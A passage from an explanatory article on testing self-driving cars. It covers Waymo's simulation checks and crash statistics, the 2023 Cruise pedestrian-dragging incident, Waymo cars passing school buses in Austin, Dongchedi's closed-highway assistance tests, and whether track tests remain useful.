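Comparing total collisions can still hide dangerous disagreements. Suppose the simulator predicts ten collisions in the 70 scenarios and the real car has eight, but only five of those eight are in scenarios where the simulator predicted one. The totals meet the rule, although the simulator missed three real collisions. The check also needs targets that a car can hit safely, such as pedestrian and cyclist dummies, so it probably provides weaker evidence about conflicts with other vehicles, which make up just over half the set.

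Road driving revealed gaps in Waymo's scenario database. Waymo reviewed 419 simulated collisions, each created by continuing a drive in simulation after a safety driver had taken over. The database didn't cover 106 of them (25%), even though it held thousands of scenarios and Waymo had years of road data. Of those 106, 46 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways. Waymo added scenarios to fill the gaps.

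Kusano and colleagues don't use the tests to estimate a crash rate, because the scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur. They also exclude sensor failures, which Waymo tests separately.

### Waymo's record on the road

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with police records for human drivers in the same five metropolitan areas, adjusted for the streets where its cars drive.

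| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The last row corresponds to about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The distance is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for fatalities, but their figure applies only if there are no deaths. Waymo's category combines deaths with serious injuries, so the result doesn't support a claim about deaths alone.

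Differences in reporting could affect the injury comparison. Companies must report every crash with an alleged injury, while many human drivers' crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo therefore adjusts the human injury rate by assuming that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, still almost four times Waymo's.

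Outside analyses have found similar results. An IIHS study in July 2026 found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports that Austin was an exception. Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there, so the result for a city can depend on which crashes and miles an analyst counts.

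Insurance claims avoid some of the reporting problem because people have a financial reason to file them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population. Compared with recent cars with modern driver assistance, it had 86% and 90% fewer, respectively.

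The collision avoidance tests agree with the road record: Waymo's system matched an attentive driver in staged conflicts and went on to crash much less than real drivers. This is encouraging evidence for the method, but it comes from one company. Waymo has also changed its software many times since 2022 and used other tests to decide when the cars were ready. A stronger check would compare several systems, including some with poor test results, but nobody would want to put those on the road without a driver.

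Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes, which made up almost half of all their injury crashes. The front-to-rear count includes crashes in which another driver hit the Waymo from behind, but Waymo's collision score leaves out impacts to the rear of its car. The tests therefore provide the least evidence about the type of crash with the smallest improvement.

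### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) as it tried to pull over. She was seriously injured but survived.

IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* reports that Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise, found that the car had correctly detected and tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle before the first impact. After the car itself hit the pedestrian, its software wrongly classified the event as a side collision, for which the programmed response was to move out of traffic. Carrier Management (2024) adds that the car had lost track of where the pedestrian was and misjudged its own position.

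Pulling over is usually a good response after a minor collision, so the vehicle would have passed a track test with an ordinary side impact. Cruise wrote in its recall notice that the fault could occur after a vehicle hit a pedestrian low on the ground. The recall covered 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA.

A track test could have found this fault. A crew could place a dummy on the ground in front of the car, let the car hit it at low speed and see whether it stays put. The equipment is simple, and if the software got the response wrong every time, one run would be enough. But someone would have had to think of the case first. Many tests also stop at the moment of impact, because the car has already failed. Waymo's track checks let the car continue in automated mode after it hits a dummy, so testers can see what it does next.

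According to Cruise, the California regulator suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October and said one reason was that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the day after the collision. Track tests cannot address how a company reports a collision to regulators.

### Waymo and school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo in Georgia failed to stop properly. The school district in Austin, Texas, then checked the cameras on its buses. In a November letter to Waymo, the district said the company's cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the start of the school year, about 1.5 times a week. In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

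Five of the 19 incidents came after 5 November, when Waymo said in a letter that software updates were in place. Waymo said the mid-November updates had made its cars better than human drivers at this task, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall*. It refused to suspend service around school hours and, on 10 December, filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

In early December the district offered Waymo its buses and a parking lot for tests. *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* (School Transportation News) reports that Waymo brought two cars and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo described its work with the district as data collection (Washington Times, 2025), so the session was probably meant partly to record different buses.

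The violations continued. The NTSB, the US transport safety board, is examining incidents on 12 and 14 January 2026 and hasn't yet determined the cause. Education Week (2026) reports that the district had documented 23 incidents by 23 January, when the NTSB opened its investigation. The district had counted 20 by 5 December, so the rate had fallen, although schools were closed for part of that time.

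Unlike the scenario in the Cruise case, this one was easy to list in advance, since it appears in every American driving test. It was hard to catch on a track because the cars rarely failed. Suppose Waymos in Austin met stopped school buses 300 times a week and passed illegally 1.5 times, a failure rate of 0.5%. Ten staged runs would all pass 95% of the time, and even 300 would miss the fault about one time in five. A parking lot also lacks much of what could confuse the software on a real street, such as a bus that switches on its lights just as the car draws level, or one half hidden behind a queue of traffic.

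Staged runs would work better if engineers first used the bus recordings to find the conditions the failures had in common, then reproduced those conditions on the track. If the car failed in half of such runs, five runs would have a 97% chance of revealing the fault. Repeating these runs after an update would give a fair first check of the fix, though not of the software's other behaviour.

Waymo's crash statistics didn't reveal this problem either, because nobody had reported an injury. The evidence came from cameras that belonged to someone else.

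### Dongchedi's closed-road tests

In July 2025 the Chinese car platform Dongchedi, owned by ByteDance, and the state broadcaster CCTV tested driver assistance in 36 cars. They closed a real highway and staged crashes with dummies, mock vehicles and surrounding traffic. ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi’s ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025) reports that no car passed all 15 highway and city scenarios. Profit's *Tesla beats Chinese rivals in assisted driving test* (2025) reports that Tesla's Model 3 and Model X each passed five of the six highway scenarios, more than their Chinese rivals.

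Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) gives 216 crashes in its headline. That figure is 36 cars times six scenarios, and some cars passed, so it can't be the number of crashes. ChinaEVHome counts 183 highway tests. Electrek's *Tesla tops 2nd Chinese self-driving test, with deadly results from some brands*, which covers city driving, again ranks Tesla first, though Tesla had some problems.

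Critics said the organisers had controlled the conditions too loosely, and alleged that people had interfered in some runs or blocked sensors had affected the results. Dongchedi replied that the results reflected performance only in those scenarios, not the systems' overall ability, iChongqing reports. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, promoted the ranking, while Tesla's head in China played it down. Chinese regulators repeated that drivers remain responsible, according to KrASIA's *Dongchedi defends assisted driving tests*.

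The objection about repeatability is strong when each car gets about one run per scenario. If two equally good cars each had a 50% chance of passing each of the six highway scenarios, their scores would differ by at least two passes 39% of the time, so a car that passes four isn't reliably better than one that passes two. Loosely controlled traffic makes this worse, because a staged lorry that moves half a second late can give one car an easier test. Tesla's lead is harder to attribute to chance, since two of its models did equally well.

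The failures still matter despite that objection, because a car that hit a dummy in a plausible situation, with its sensors clear and nobody interfering, can do so again in the same situation. Dongchedi's tests are therefore better at finding faults than at ranking cars. Their results apply to driver assistance when the driver does nothing, although drivers aren't supposed to use it that way.

The China Automotive Engineering Research Institute later ran a more systematic programme, with thousands of tests on more than 40 models, according to GMT8 Press' *62.58%! Domestic intelligent driving has become standard* (2025). The tests covered more than 20 highway situations and more than 30 in cities, and the institute concluded that driver assistance in China had improved significantly. Running so many tests addresses some of the criticism of one-off tests, but buyers can't use a general finding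 of improvement to decide which car to trust.

### Are track tests still needed?

Waymo's practice is the best argument that track tests have become marginal. It scored all 13,000 scenarios in simulation because a track crew couldn't repeat them for each software release, and by 2022 it was already generating more of its new scenarios with simulated sensor data. Simulators can also search for situations that nobody has listed. *TeraSim* (2025) describes simulated traffic built to do this and to estimate a crash rate, which track tests can't do.

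Crash rates from simulators are still uncertain. TeraSim's estimate for Autoware is 4.16 crashes per thousand miles, about 2,000 times the human rate it uses. Liu and colleagues' later estimate, apparently from the same 936 hours of computing, is about 1,000 times the human rate. Autoware did far worse than a human driver in those tests by either estimate, but for a better system, a factor of two could determine whether it counts as safer than a person.

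Fleet data are a stronger argument against track testing. Waymo's cars drove about 16 million driverless miles a month in the first half of 2026. At the company's current crash rate, that distance produces about 11 injury crashes. If an update doubled the risk, Waymo would see about 21 in the next month and probably notice. No affordable number of track runs could detect a change that small across so many situations at once.

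But that method finds the fault through crashes that hurt people, and few companies have such a fleet. A developer with 100 cars that each cover 50,000 miles a year drives 5 million miles. If it has no serious-injury crashes that year, the 3/*n* bound on its serious-injury crash rate is 0.6 per million miles, almost three times the human rate in Waymo's comparison. Until the year ends, its evidence has to come from simulation, and someone has to check the simulator against a real car.

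That check needs far fewer runs than estimating a crash rate. At 36 runs a day, a crew can drive 70 scenarios once each in about two days, or three times each in about six days. Waymo repeats the check whenever it starts driverless service in a new area, and its purchase of the Arizona proving ground in 2026 suggests that it expects to keep testing on tracks.

Outside testers such as IIHS, Dongchedi and approval authorities need the track even more than the companies do, because they can't run a maker's software in their own simulators and usually see a fleet's record only after the fact. With a closed road, a dummy and a car bought from a dealer, they can show that a system fails to detect a pedestrian in the dark.
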